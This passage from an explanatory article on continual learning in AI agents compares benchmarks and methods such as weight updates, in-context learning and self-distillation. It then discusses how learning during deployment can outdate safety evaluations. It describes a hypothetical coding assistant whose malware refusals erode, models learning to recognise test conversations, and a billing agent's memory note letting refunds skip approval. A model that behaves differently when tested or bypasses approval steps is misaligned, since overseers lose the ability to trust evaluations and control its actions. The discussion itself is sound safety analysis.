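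Other benchmarks test how far experience carries over to later tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five sequences of 100 tasks and measures learning as the difference in performance between doing the tasks in order and doing each one independently. *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 series of five related assignments from 89 professional roles. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL by Shu and colleagues uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test agents' memory and their ability to combine what they learned from different tasks.

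### Evidence for and against updating the weights

Fallah and colleagues compared weight updates with in-context learning on the same experience. They divided their 100 attack scenarios into five groups and tested the model after each group. The table shows the percentage of attacks the model withstood in later groups and in all groups at the end. Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best result on an earlier group to its final result on that group. PPO and REINFORCE++ are policy gradient algorithms.

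| Method | Later groups | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 27.2 |
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

In-context learning shows the most forgetting, although it changes no weights. New examples in the context may have distracted the model from older ones. Chance also inflates the measure of forgetting, because subtracting the final result from the best of several noisy results usually gives a positive number, even if the model forgot nothing. All the tests involved the same kind of attack, so they don't show whether training damaged unrelated abilities.

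Training also helped more than memory in ENGRAM's tests. The trained model without the memory beat the original model with it on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.9 points, and using both worked best. On household tasks, the success rate was 82.1% with only the memory, 85.1% with only the training and 90.3% with the full system. Lorica describes another experiment in which training a 9-billion-parameter model with guidance from a stronger one raised its success on unseen puzzles from about 18% to 62%. Part of that gain came from learning to use the agent software.

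These experiments had a verifier, known outcomes or a stronger teacher. A deployed agent often has none of these. Training it would then put the judge's mistakes into the weights, where they are harder to find than in a memory. Notes can be enough for simple preferences, as the OpenClaw-RL experiments showed. Training is most justified when the agent has many reliable lessons about a skill that is hard to write down.

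### Safety evaluations that go out of date

Developers and government institutes usually test a model for dangerous behaviour before release and assume that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how learning in deployment undermines this assumption. In its example, a coding assistant passes a test for refusing to write malware and then continues to learn from users. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons. If training rewards satisfying them, the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it, and the test result no longer describes the model in use.

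The example is hypothetical, but the experiments in which mathematics training weakened a model's safety make it plausible. Frequent updates also leave little time for new evaluations. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor has, can run automatic tests each time, but experts can't examine every version by hand. With continuous testing, the test conversations may also enter the training data and teach the model to recognise tests, so developers would need to keep those conversations out.

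The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a log of what a model has learned and requiring a new evaluation when the model moves too far from the version evaluators tested. It also suggests separating the parts of a model that support safe behaviour from the parts that learn, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. KL divergence is an obvious way to measure how far a model has moved from the tested version, but it predicted forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others. If it is averaged over ordinary requests, it could also miss a large change in how the model responds to rare, dangerous ones.

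The article treats stored documents as a smaller problem, because a developer can delete a harmful one. But these documents can also make an evaluation out of date. If evaluators test the billing agent with an empty memory, they learn little about how it will behave a year later, when its memory includes a note that a certain customer's refunds don't need approval.
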